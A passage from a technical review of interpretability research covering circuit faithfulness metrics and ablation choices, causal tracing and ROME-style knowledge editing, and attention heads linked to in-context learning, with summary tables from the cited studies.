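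Most of these extreme values come from a small denominator. If the full model's measure changes by only 0.05 between the clean and corrupted prompts, a circuit that changes it by 0.45 has a faithfulness of 9 and an unfaithfulness of 8, although its error before division is only 0.40. Wu and colleagues found that unfaithfulness was highest on the prompts where the full model's change was smallest. The error before division was instead larger where the full model's change was larger.

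The denominator is only part of the explanation. As the full model's change gets smaller, the scores of the most important connections shrink considerably, but those of the many minor ones barely change, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of the total. Wu and colleagues consider the extreme values largely harmless, and the absolute errors support this. But by their own account, the circuit leaves out relatively more of the computation on prompts where the full model's change is small.

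The choice of average can hide or exaggerate the problem, as two prompts show:

| | Change in full model | Change in circuit | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 0.05 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 8.00 |
| Average of the two scores | | | 4.03 |
| Score from the summed changes | 4.05 | 4.25 | 0.05 |

Wu and colleagues prefer to sum the changes first, because this gives little weight to prompts on which the full model's measure hardly changes. Summing first also matches how the search averages scores over prompts, but it lets errors in opposite directions cancel. If a circuit changes the measure by 3.80 on one prompt and 4.20 on another, and the full model changes it by 4.00 on both, the summed score shows a perfect match.

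### What replaces the rest of the model

Faithfulness also depends on the values that replace everything outside the circuit, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3 and a circuit's is 2. If replacing all the model's activations with those from a corrupted prompt gives -3, the circuit's faithfulness is 5/6. If replacing them with averages gives 0, its faithfulness is 2/3, even though the circuit's output is still 2. In practice, the circuit's output usually changes too, because its components receive different inputs.

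Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing a component's value. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm from misleading information in the new value, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or may clash with the other activations in a way that never occurred in training. A component's importance score should measure only deletion.

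Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average loss between the ablated model's predictions and the full model's

Replacing a component's output with a constant removes all its information about the individual prompt. The best constant does no more damage on average than any other replacement that ignores the prompt, because a random replacement's expected loss is the average of the losses from its possible values, and the best constant's loss is no higher than any of those.

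For example, suppose a component's output is +1 on half of the prompts and -1 on the other half, and later layers use only its square. Zero and mean ablation both replace the output with 0, which changes the square from 1 to 0 and may damage the prediction badly. Optimal ablation can replace it with +1, which keeps the square at 1 and leaves the prediction unchanged. It therefore assigns the component no importance, which is correct because only the sign varies between prompts and later layers don't use it.

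Li and Janson compared the methods on every attention head and feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small, using a name-completion task. The first column of numbers shows, for the median component, the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each method. The second shows each method's rank correlation with patching from a matched prompt with different names.

| Replacement value | Optimal ablation's damage as a share | Rank correlation with matched prompt |
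|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11% | 0.59 |
| Mean | 33% | 0.83 |
| Output on a random prompt | 18% | 0.83 |
| Output on a matched prompt | 89% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.91 |

Spoofing accounts for about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation for the typical component. Matched prompts avoid most spoofing because they share nearly all their words with the original, but many behaviours have no natural matched prompt. A matched prompt may also leave useful information in place, since its activations still depend on the original sentence.

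The constant used in optimal ablation can still contain information that is the same for every prompt in the task, such as the fact that the answer is a name, so a component that supplies only this information would seem unimportant. The method also takes a lot of computation for circuits, because researchers have to find the constants by gradient descent and the best values depend on which components the circuit leaves out. Li and Janson report that searching with optimal ablation produced smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier methods, but ACDC and EAP can't use it because they would need new constants for every candidate circuit.

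*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows that results also depend on which connections the test replaces. Some tests keep all outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. A stricter test that kept only the circuit's own connections lowered accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The looser test had obscured both how incomplete the circuits were and how well they transferred between conditions.

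### Higher scores for worse circuits

Researchers often use faithfulness to choose between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how often this leads to the wrong choice. It compares pairs of circuits of the same size for the same task, scoring each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts and then measuring its behaviour on another 100, usually as the percentage of answers that match the full model's. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score behaves worse.

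The circuits came from 30 runs each of four search methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC, and one that learns which connections to keep. The table covers four tasks in pretrained models: completing names, choosing a later year, completing acronyms and completing Python documentation. It gives the share of misranked pairs, with the average loss in matching answers in brackets.

| Replacement value | KL divergence | Logit difference | Probability difference |
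|---|---|---|---|
| Output on another prompt | 18.0% (1.39 points) | 16.4% (1.25) | 17.6% (2.01) |
| Mean | 27.6% (2.28) | 27.0% (1.99) | 30.4% (3.79) |
| Zero | 41.2% (5.55) | 38.2% (4.60) | 39.9% (5.75) |

The choice of measure hardly affects these totals, but the choice of replacement value more than doubles them. Part of that increase comes from the comparison itself, because the behaviour test always used activations from other prompts, whichever value the faithfulness test used. Many of the reversals are also small. In the first row under KL divergence, the median loss was 0.67 points, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs lost five points or more. Geng and colleagues tested each prompt with three different replacements, so for a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of 0.67 points is a difference of two answers in 300, which could easily be chance.

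The results also differ greatly between tasks, which the totals don't show. In a second experiment, Geng and colleagues made circuits by replacing some of the connections in a published circuit, from one connection up to three quarters of them, with connections from outside it. This gave 16,110 pairs for each of the two tasks below, both in GPT-2 small.

| Task and replacement value | KL divergence | Logit difference | Probability difference |
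|---|---|---|---|
| Names, another prompt | 6% | 3% | 10% |
| Names, mean | 25% | 8% | 8% |
| Names, zero | 20% | 79% | 74% |
| Years, another prompt | 4% | 9% | 3% |
| Years, mean | 6% | 11% | 5% |
| Years, zero | 53% | 25% | 30% |

When activations are replaced with those from other prompts, all three measures usually rank the better circuit higher. With zero ablation, logit difference does worse than chance for names, and KL divergence does no better than chance for years. In the pairs for years that KL divergence misranked with zero ablation, the higher-ranked circuit gave a correct later year 25.5 percentage points less often on average than the other circuit. No measure is best in every case, but these results are a strong reason to avoid zero ablation when comparing circuits.

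Geng and colleagues also tested ten small models with known circuits, where the measures differed more. With activations from other prompts, KL divergence misranked 8.7% of pairs of circuits found by the search methods, probability difference 7.4% and logit difference 21.7%. The logit difference figure may be higher because their definition subtracts the average logit of all wrong answers, including implausible ones.

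Comparing several measures, as Heimersheim and Nanda advise, reduces ranking errors but doesn't eliminate them. For circuits that the search methods found in pretrained models, KL divergence alone misranked 29% of pairs across the three replacement values. All three measures ranked the worse circuit higher in 8.5% of pairs.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit normally receive inputs from the rest of the model, and replacing those inputs changes what the components do. One circuit can then score higher because the replacements disrupt it less. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs with a loss of at least 0.5 points and restored some of the missing inputs to their values in the intact model. For 96 pairs, they found a set of inputs that reversed the ranking, which they checked on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring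 about 5% of the possible groups of inputs was enough, and these were typically all the missing inputs of a single component.

The search tried up to 50 sets of inputs per pair, but the check on new prompts makes chance an unlikely explanation, so the replaced inputs can determine which circuit scores higher. The result does not provide a better faithfulness score, because the restored inputs may contain information that the circuit could not compute itself. Matching the full model's answers is also only an indirect test of whether a circuit uses the same mechanism.

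### Rounding errors in KL scores

Even with a suitable replacement value, the computed score may be wrong. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined the KL functions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*. KL divergence falls with the square of a small effect, so most connections in a model have extremely small scores. The standard formula computes such a score by adding much larger positive and negative terms that nearly cancel. Single precision, the usual number format, stores only about seven significant digits, so the result may be mostly rounding error.

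Yang and colleagues used an existing circuit library to ablate connections one at a time and compared its scores with more precise calculations. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative or more than 10% off.

| Task and model | Wrong scores | Negative scores | Correct connections in the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion, GPT-2 small | 19% | 1,449 of 32,477 | 100% |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | 46% | 3,271 of 32,477 | 100% |
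| Name completion, GPT-2 medium | 59% | 4,401 of 29,999 | 100% |

The errors mostly affect scores below about one millionth, so the largest scores keep their ranks. GPT-2 medium has more errors because its scores are smaller, with a median of 0.00000003 compared with 0.0000009 for GPT-2 small on the same task. In single precision, a researcher who only wants the most important connections can ignore the errors. They matter more when a search keeps every connection above a very low threshold, because rounding then determines which of the weakest connections stay.

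Half precision, which stores about three significant digits, is much less reliable. On GPT-2 medium, only 38% of the library's top 1,000 connections belonged there. In BF16, another 16-bit format, 2.5% of the name-completion scores for GPT-2 small were wrong by this definition, but 15% of the top 1,000 connections were misplaced. Evidently, errors smaller than 10% can change the order of connections with similar scores.

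The common advice is to set negative values to zero, but this leaves the inaccurate positive scores unchanged. Yang and colleagues instead compute the divergence directly from the logits, without first rounding the probabilities, and rewrite the sum:

KL = sum of q_i (w_i exp(w_i) - exp(w_i) + 1) over all tokens i

Here p_i is the token's probability in the full model, q_i is its probability after the ablation, and w_i is log(p_i/q_i). The extra terms add up to zero because both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so the total is the ordinary KL divergence. None of the new terms can be negative, so they no longer cancel one another. A separate series gives each term accurately when w_i is close to zero. With this method, none of the single-precision scores were wrong. In half precision, the top 1,000 for GPT-2 medium was 99.9% correct.

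## Locating factual knowledge and editing it

Researchers also use component scores to decide where to change a model. If a few layers store the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, editing those layers' weights should be the best way to change the model's output about its location. Studies of factual recall have tested this assumption.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for such layers with causal tracing, a form of denoising. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it takes three runs:

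1. Run the model normally, save all its activations, and record the probability of "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the input vectors of "The Space Needle". The model then loses track of the subject, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore a saved activation at one layer and token position, and let the remaining layers recompute.

The score of the restored activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus that in the second.

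Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completes correctly. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the normal run and 8.5% in the run with noise. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss. Late layers at the last position of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, since the model predicts from that position.

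To separate the effects of feed-forward and attention layers, they restored the outputs of each kind alone. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten adjacent layers at once. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, with the peak around the 17th layer, compared with only 1.6 for attention layers.

Restoring the residual stream early in the model also gives later feed-forward layers a clean input. In a further test, Meng and colleagues therefore kept the feed-forward outputs for the subject's last token fixed to their noisy values. Restoring the stream then lost its effect in the lowest layers but kept most of it in higher layers, so the feed-forward layers in between must add something necessary for the answer.

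From these results they proposed that middle feed-forward layers recall the subject's properties at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. Some facts did not fit the pattern. For example, when the model named the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last token, "Player".

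### From tracing to ROME

If feed-forward layers recall facts in this way, changing one such layer should be enough to change a fact. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues built to test this, treats the layer's output matrix W as a lookup table. The neurons' activations form a key k, and the layer's output W k is the value stored under that key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME proceeds as follows:

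1. Average the neurons' activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random texts that end with the subject. This gives the key k\*.
2. Use gradient descent to find an output vector v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when inserted at that point. A KL penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the edit doesn't change what kind of thing the subject is.
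3. Change W so that it returns v\* for the key k\* and disturbs the values of other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

new W = W + (v\* - W k\*) (C⁻¹ k\*)ᵀ / (k\* · C⁻¹ k\*)

The matrix C records how strongly the neurons are active, alone and together, on a sample of Wikipedia text. Suppose a layer has two neurons and one output, with W = (2, 1) and k\* = (1, 1), so the current value is 3, and the desired value is 5. If the first neuron is more active on ordinary text, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the formula adds 0.4 to the first weight and 1.6 to the second. The new weights, 2.4 and 2.6, give 5. The total squared disturbance to existing values is 4 × 0.4² + 1.6² = 3.2, whereas adding 1 to each weight would make it 5.

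Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts to insert. In GPT-J, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 99.9% of the edited prompts and 99.1% of their paraphrases. For similar subjects, whose facts should not change, the true answer was more probable than the new one in 78.9% of cases, down from 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the facts just as reliably but lowered this figure to 10.3%.

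Meng et al. also applied ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and carried over to paraphrases best around the 18th layer, close to where tracing scores peaked. They took this to confirm that the layers identified by tracing store the facts. But the tracing and editing results are both averages over many facts, so they don't show whether the layer with the highest tracing score for a particular fact is the best place to edit it.

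### Comparing tracing scores with edits

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison fact by fact. They traced 652 CounterFact prompts that GPT-J completes correctly, restoring five feed-forward layers at a time. A layer's score was the largest share of the lost probability it recovered at any token position. For many facts, the highest-scoring layer was outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing GPT-J, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

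They then edited each fact separately at nine of the model's 28 layers and measured success by the rewrite score:

rewrite score = (probability of new answer after edit - before edit) / (1 - before edit)

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, facts with higher tracing scores were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of -0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. In a regression over all facts and layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8%.

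The 94.7% figure needs careful interpretation because most of the variation must come from the last layer. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every other tested layer. Edits at the last layer can be expected to fail because ROME changes the output at the subject's last token, and no later attention layer remains to carry the change to the end of the prompt. At the other layers, nearly every edit succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to predict.

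Paraphrases provide a better test because the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation in how well ROME's edits carried over to them. Adding the tracing results still raised the explained variation by only 2.4 percentage points. Hase and colleagues obtained similar results with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, other window sizes, and a localisation method that replaces activations with zeros. Tracing also did no better on the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers.

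### Other editing problems

Tracing restores a true fact rather than inserting a false one, so Hase and colleagues tried four variants of the editing task. They used ROME, its successor MEMIT (which spreads the change over several layers), and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The last column shows how much of the variation in rewrite scores tracing explained beyond the choice of layer, in percentage points, across the four methods.

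| Problem | Goal for "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Make "Sweden" likely | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Make likely whatever the model answers when the subject is noisy | 0 to 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 0 to 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 0 to 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely despite noise on the subject | 0.3 to 3.2 |

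The relationship was strongest for fact forcing with fine-tuning, where both the input and the goal match those of causal tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by its tracing score. Editing five layers, to match the five that tracing restores, made little difference.

The training objective for erasure only requires "Spain" to become unlikely, so an edit can succeed by promoting other answers without removing whatever produced "Spain". This may explain the erasure result, which is perhaps the most surprising because one would expect a fact's location to matter most for removing it.

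### How an edit can work in the wrong layer

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply. This is possible because layers add their outputs to a shared residual stream. ROME also chooses v\* by its effect on the final answer after all later layers have run, so v\* can compensate for what those layers add.

Suppose layers 16 to 20 give "Seattle" a lead of 4 logits over "Paris". If an edit in layer 6 adds 10 to the final logit of "Paris", then "Paris" leads by 6, although the weights in layers 16 to 20 are unchanged. The edit may also change the input to those layers so that they no longer retrieve "Seattle". An edit after layer 20 can work too, as long as later attention layers still read from the subject's last token.

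This account agrees with Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could store a given fact. If so, where a fact is stored should make little difference to where a new one can be written, and a successful edit in a layer is poor evidence that the layer held the original fact.

The two groups disagree about how interchangeable layers are. Meng and colleagues cite a 2021 study of BERT by Zhao and colleagues for the finding that reordering layers changes a model's behaviour very little, while Hase and colleagues cite the same study for the claim that arbitrary swaps do great damage. That claim makes it puzzling that edits succeed in so many layers. Hase and colleagues leave the override explanation for others to test.

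### What the mismatch means for tracing

Causal tracing may show where information passes rather than where the model stores it, because it restores activations, while stored facts are in the weights. A restored activation carries everything that earlier layers contributed to it, as in the "Nobel Peace" example. Meng and colleagues' freezing test shows that the middle feed-forward layers are needed, but not that their weights alone contain the fact.

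Hase and colleagues similarly argue that tracing shows where representations carry factual information, which is a different question from where best to intervene. They still consider tracing useful because it drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

Another possibility is that the tracing score itself is unreliable. Zhang and Nanda re-tested it and found that the lead of the subject's last token over other tokens depends on the measure and the type of corruption. The window also biases the score. With a window of ten layers, the score for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, while the score for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, which gives layer 5 an advantage over the layers below it. Hase and colleagues found that peaks moved towards the two ends of the model as they narrowed the window.

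The layer identified also depends on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower to layer 16 with "is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". These are single examples, but a method that edits one layer needs a result that varies less with wording. Better scores might predict the results of edits more accurately. The zeroing test makes noise an unlikely explanation for the mismatch, but it also measured effects in probability, so it doesn't show whether logit differences would do better.

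Editing success may also be the wrong standard for judging localisation. Many studies support a claim about where a model stores something by showing that changing that place changes the model's behaviour. Hase and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether the same change would work elsewhere. When edits succeed in almost every layer, a successful edit does not identify which layer stores the fact.

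The best layer to edit also depends on what counts as success. In one test, Hase and colleagues measured whether an edit left the model's general description of the subject intact, for instance whether the model still described an island as an island after they edited its location. Editing later layers generally worked better on this measure, while editing earlier layers worked better on most of their other measures.

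### Tests on newer models

Hase and colleagues caution that their results cover only short factual prompts and models of up to six billion parameters. Researchers still use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit in newer models. *Moir* (2026) traced the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models and, for each version, selected the six adjacent layers with the largest total effect to edit. It then edited only the instruction-tuned versions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest effects were in layers 2 to 8, peaking at layer 4.

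The correlation between tracing scores and editing success differs between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. Across layers, the correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream still worked well in layers where tracing scores had declined. Gradient-based attribution and removal of feed-forward layers agreed closely with tracing in both models, so the mismatch in Dream is not specific to tracing.

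The 0.98 correlation is compatible with the near-zero correlations in GPT-J because it comes from a comparison across layers, like that of Meng and colleagues, whereas Hase and colleagues compared facts edited at the same layer. Tracing can identify a good range of layers for a model without showing which of them to edit for a particular fact. Given the result for Dream, the diffusion study chose its editing layers by trying out edits directly.

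The method of choosing layers made only a small difference in a test on Gemma 3, which accepts images as well as text. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing the last three layers, layers chosen by causal tracing, and layers chosen separately for each input. Compared with using the last three layers, tracing raised the success rate of edits from 94.8% to 95.2% and one generalisation score from 70.9 to 75.0, but lowered a score for leaving other knowledge intact from 19.8 to 17.4. Choosing layers for each input gave 96.0%, 76.3 and 19.7 on these measures, but did worst of the three on a second generalisation score.

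### Choosing layers for chains of facts

Choosing sites by attribution does not guarantee good edits. Meng and colleagues tested an editor that uses gradients to find what Dai and colleagues call "knowledge neurons" and then changes them. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one in only 28.7% of cases after editing, compared with 22.2% without any edit. This poor result may be due as much to how the editor changes the weights as to which neurons it chooses.

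ACE, by Yang and colleagues, is an editing method for questions that require several facts. If an edit changes Mark Trumbo's sport from basketball to football, the model should also change its answer about the country his sport comes from. ACE ranks layers using Yu and Ananiadou's scores for value and query neurons. It edits the top value layers first and then the top query layers, using the weight update from PMET, an earlier editor based on MEMIT.

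The table compares ACE with editors that use fixed layers, on questions from the MQuAKE-3K dataset that the unedited models could answer. It gives the percentage of correct answers after edits to one or four facts in a chain, and the average over all questions.

| Editor | GPT-J, one fact | GPT-J, four facts | GPT-J, average | Qwen3-8B, one fact | Qwen3-8B, four facts | Qwen3-8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
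| ROME | 44.5 | 5.1 | 35.0 | 35.1 | 7.1 | 28.8 |
| MEMIT | 64.3 | 8.2 | 38.6 | 29.8 | 4.2 | 18.7 |
| PMET | 49.3 | 17.0 | 37.0 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 20.8 |
| ACE | 45.3 | 43.3 | 46.5 | 60.2 | 47.6 | 58.2 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise ACE's gains of 9.4 and 37.5 points over PMET, but its gains over the best competing editor for each model are smaller, at 7.9 and 29.5 points. In GPT-J, ACE's main advantage is with several edited facts, and MEMIT and PMET do better with only one.

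ACE still scored highest when every editor changed the same number of layers, so the layer count does not explain its lead. With nine layers of GPT-J, ACE scored 46.5% and the next-best editor 39.5%. With eight layers of Qwen3-8B, ACE scored 58.2% and the next-best editor 30.2%. Leaving out ACE's top three query layers lowered its average score by a relative 17% in GPT-J and 22% in Qwen3-8B. Leaving out its top two value layers lowered the score by 27% in GPT-J and 40% in Qwen3-8B.

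These results favour the chosen layers over the fixed ones, but they don't isolate the effect of the choice of layers. ACE also edits with prompts that chain several facts, which could account for part of its advantage. Leaving out a layer reduces the amount of editing as well as removing an important site. None of these comparisons applies the same procedure and prompts to an equal number of randomly chosen layers, which would be a stronger control.

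It is unclear which layers ACE edits in GPT-J. The experimental settings list query layers 3 to 8 and value layers 26 to 28, but the analysis gives query layers 16 to 18 and value layers 28 to 30, even though GPT-J has only 28 layers.

### Choosing layers in image classifiers

In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared chosen and fixed layers more directly, although in image classifiers. They used rank-one edits to stop a classifier from relying on misleading patterns, such as a logo that an attacker has trained it to associate with the wrong class. The edit changes one layer so that the features of an image with the logo produce the same output as those of the clean image.

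The method uses integrated gradients between the two images to choose which layer to edit. The attributions within any layer add up to the same total change in the prediction, so their sums cannot rank the layers. Instead, the method combines each layer's attributions with the direction in which a rank-one edit would change its weights, and picks the layer where the result is largest. It can choose a different layer after each round of editing.

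The fixed alternative edits only the final convolutional layer, the usual choice in earlier work. The classifiers were ResNet-18 models, except on the skin images, where the model was EfficientNet-B4. The edits used one clean image in the first four rows and ten in the last.

| Measure (lower is better) | Before editing | Final layer | Chosen layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the logo attack, CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
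| Success of the logo attack, ImageNet | 87.2% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Extra accuracy from a misleading pattern, CIFAR-10 | 5.6 points | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Extra accuracy from a misleading pattern, ImageNet | 10.4 points | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Extra accuracy from coloured patches, skin images | 26.0 points | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The chosen layers did better in every row, but editing the final layer achieved most of the improvement. In the ImageNet attack test, overall accuracy was lower with the chosen layers (66.8%) than with the final layer (67.9%). Because the method can edit several layers in turn, part of its advantage may come from spreading the changes rather than choosing the right layer. In a separate experiment, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues edited eight layers of ResNet-18 one at a time and found large differences between them. The choice of layer therefore matters more here than it did for ROME in GPT-J,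 where almost every tested layer worked.

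## Locating in-context learning and other abilities

Researchers also use component scores to find the components responsible for an ability, not just a single fact. Their main test case has been in-context learning, in which a model uses examples in its prompt to do a task, without any change to its weights. For instance, given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", it should answer "late". Studies using different measures have traced this ability to two kinds of attention head.

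### Induction heads and function-vector heads

An induction head continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, the head attends to "Lovelace", the token after the first "Ada", and makes the model more likely to predict it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued early on that these heads drive in-context learning, which it measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

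The usual way to find induction heads is to give the model a random sequence twice in a row. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used 50 random tokens, r_1 to r_50, followed by their copies, r'_1 to r'_50, and computed

induction score = sum over i of (attention from r'_i to r_(i+1)) / total attention

The score is an average over 1,000 sequences and ranges from 0 to 1. It describes only a head's attention pattern, not the head's effect on the output.

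Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, instead looked for heads that carry a summary of the task, and scored them by their effect on the answer:

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples of one task, and save each head's average output at the last position.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
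3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its saved average, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.

They then averaged the score over prompts and tasks. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) restates the procedure and specifies that only the first token of an answer counts. Because the score is a change in probability, tasks where the answer's probability stays near zero probably have little influence on the average.

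In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues selected the ten highest-scoring of the 448 heads, most of them in the early-middle layers. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs for that task. They added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way up the model, at the last position. The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks, such as naming antonyms or capitals, for questions that the model answers correctly after ten proper examples.

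| Model | Shuffled examples | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Adding the average of a whole layer's residual stream to GPT-J raised accuracy to only 9.5% with no examples, so selecting heads isolates the task much better. The vector from the selected heads also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

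The vector has much less effect when added in late layers, so Todd and colleagues conclude that it triggers later computation instead of promoting the answer directly. A score of direct contributions would therefore probably miss these heads, as it missed the middle-layer heads that copy each example's class in Gao and Gao's experiment.

### A gradient score on the loss

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, scored heads without assuming what the heads do. Their model was OPT-66B, which has 66 billion parameters, 64 layers and 4,608 heads. Removing every head in turn would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects of removal with activation times gradient:

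importance = average of |head's output · slope of the loss with respect to that output|

The loss is minus the average log-probability of the right answer's tokens. Since the formula ignores the sign, a head that lowers the right answer's probability can score as high as one that raises it.

Bansal and colleagues removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important, and measured accuracy on 14 datasets of questions and reasoning tasks. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone. They scored each of the 64 feed-forward layers by removing it and measuring accuracy. They could remove only about 20% of these layers without much loss when the prompt had no examples, or 10% when it had some. Removing 70% of the heads and 20% of the feed-forward layers together lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points when the prompt had no examples.

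Some heads were important for more than one task. The rank correlation between the scores for ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and COPA, a reasoning dataset, was only 0.13, but the top 30% of heads for the two tasks shared 71% of their members, compared with 30% for random sets. Until half of the heads had been removed, it made little difference which task's ranking set the order of removal. The main results don't include removal in random order, so it is unclear how much of this tolerance depends on the score.

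It is also unclear how well the score isolates learning from examples. The rankings for prompts with no examples and prompts with five had an average correlation of 0.37, almost as high as the 0.41 between prompts with one example and prompts with five. Many of the selected heads may therefore help with the tasks whether or not the prompt contains examples.

Bansal and colleagues then measured how well each head matches and copies repeated sequences. The heads they had ranked as unimportant contributed little to the model's total matching score, so induction heads overlapped with the important ones. They took this as support for the idea that induction heads also help with more sophisticated tasks. But an overlap can also arise if the same heads, or similar ones, do something else the tasks need.

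### Removing each kind of head

Yin and Steinhardt tested that possibility in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They counted the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores as induction heads, and the 2% with the highest function-vector scores as function-vector heads. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. The scores were still related. In most models, the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads, and the typical induction head ranked in the same range by function-vector score.

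To measure the heads' effects, they replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of a model's heads with their averages and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random heads. Each prompt had ten examples and one question. They chose function-vector heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, so a head could not be chosen just because it helped with the test tasks.

Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in the larger models. Removing induction heads also lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, as earlier studies had found. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the removals, but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads, while removing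 function-vector heads still lowered it considerably. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind had similar effects.

Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros or with the output of another random head gave the same overall result. The comparison is still uneven because the function-vector score measures an effect on answers to prompts with examples, whereas the induction score measures attention on random tokens. The function-vector score is closer to the ability under test, even though the tasks were different. The exclusion rule also can't show what heads with high scores of both kinds do, since removing them may hurt performance because of either function.

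Induction heads might still matter during training. In the Pythia models, they appear after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, when accuracy on tasks with examples also begins to rise. Function-vector heads appear after about 16,000 steps. Many of these heads have high induction scores early in training, but Yin and Steinhardt found no function-vector heads that later became induction heads. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism from which the function-vector mechanism develops, although some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. Testing this would require removing induction heads during training.

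### Accuracy and token loss

Much of the disagreement comes from how in-context learning is defined. Yin and Steinhardt also measured the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th on 10,000 ordinary texts, the measure used in the early case for induction heads. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, which reverses the ranking from their other measure. The gap between the two effects narrowed as models grew.

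The two measures depend on different abilities. Ordinary text seldom contains a series of solved examples, but it often repeats names and phrases, which an induction head can copy. The difference in losses can also change for reasons unrelated to learning from context, as three hypothetical heads show.

| Head removed | Loss at 50th token | Loss at 500th token | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
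| Copies names from earlier text | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Helps mainly when there is little context | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Helps equally at every position | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

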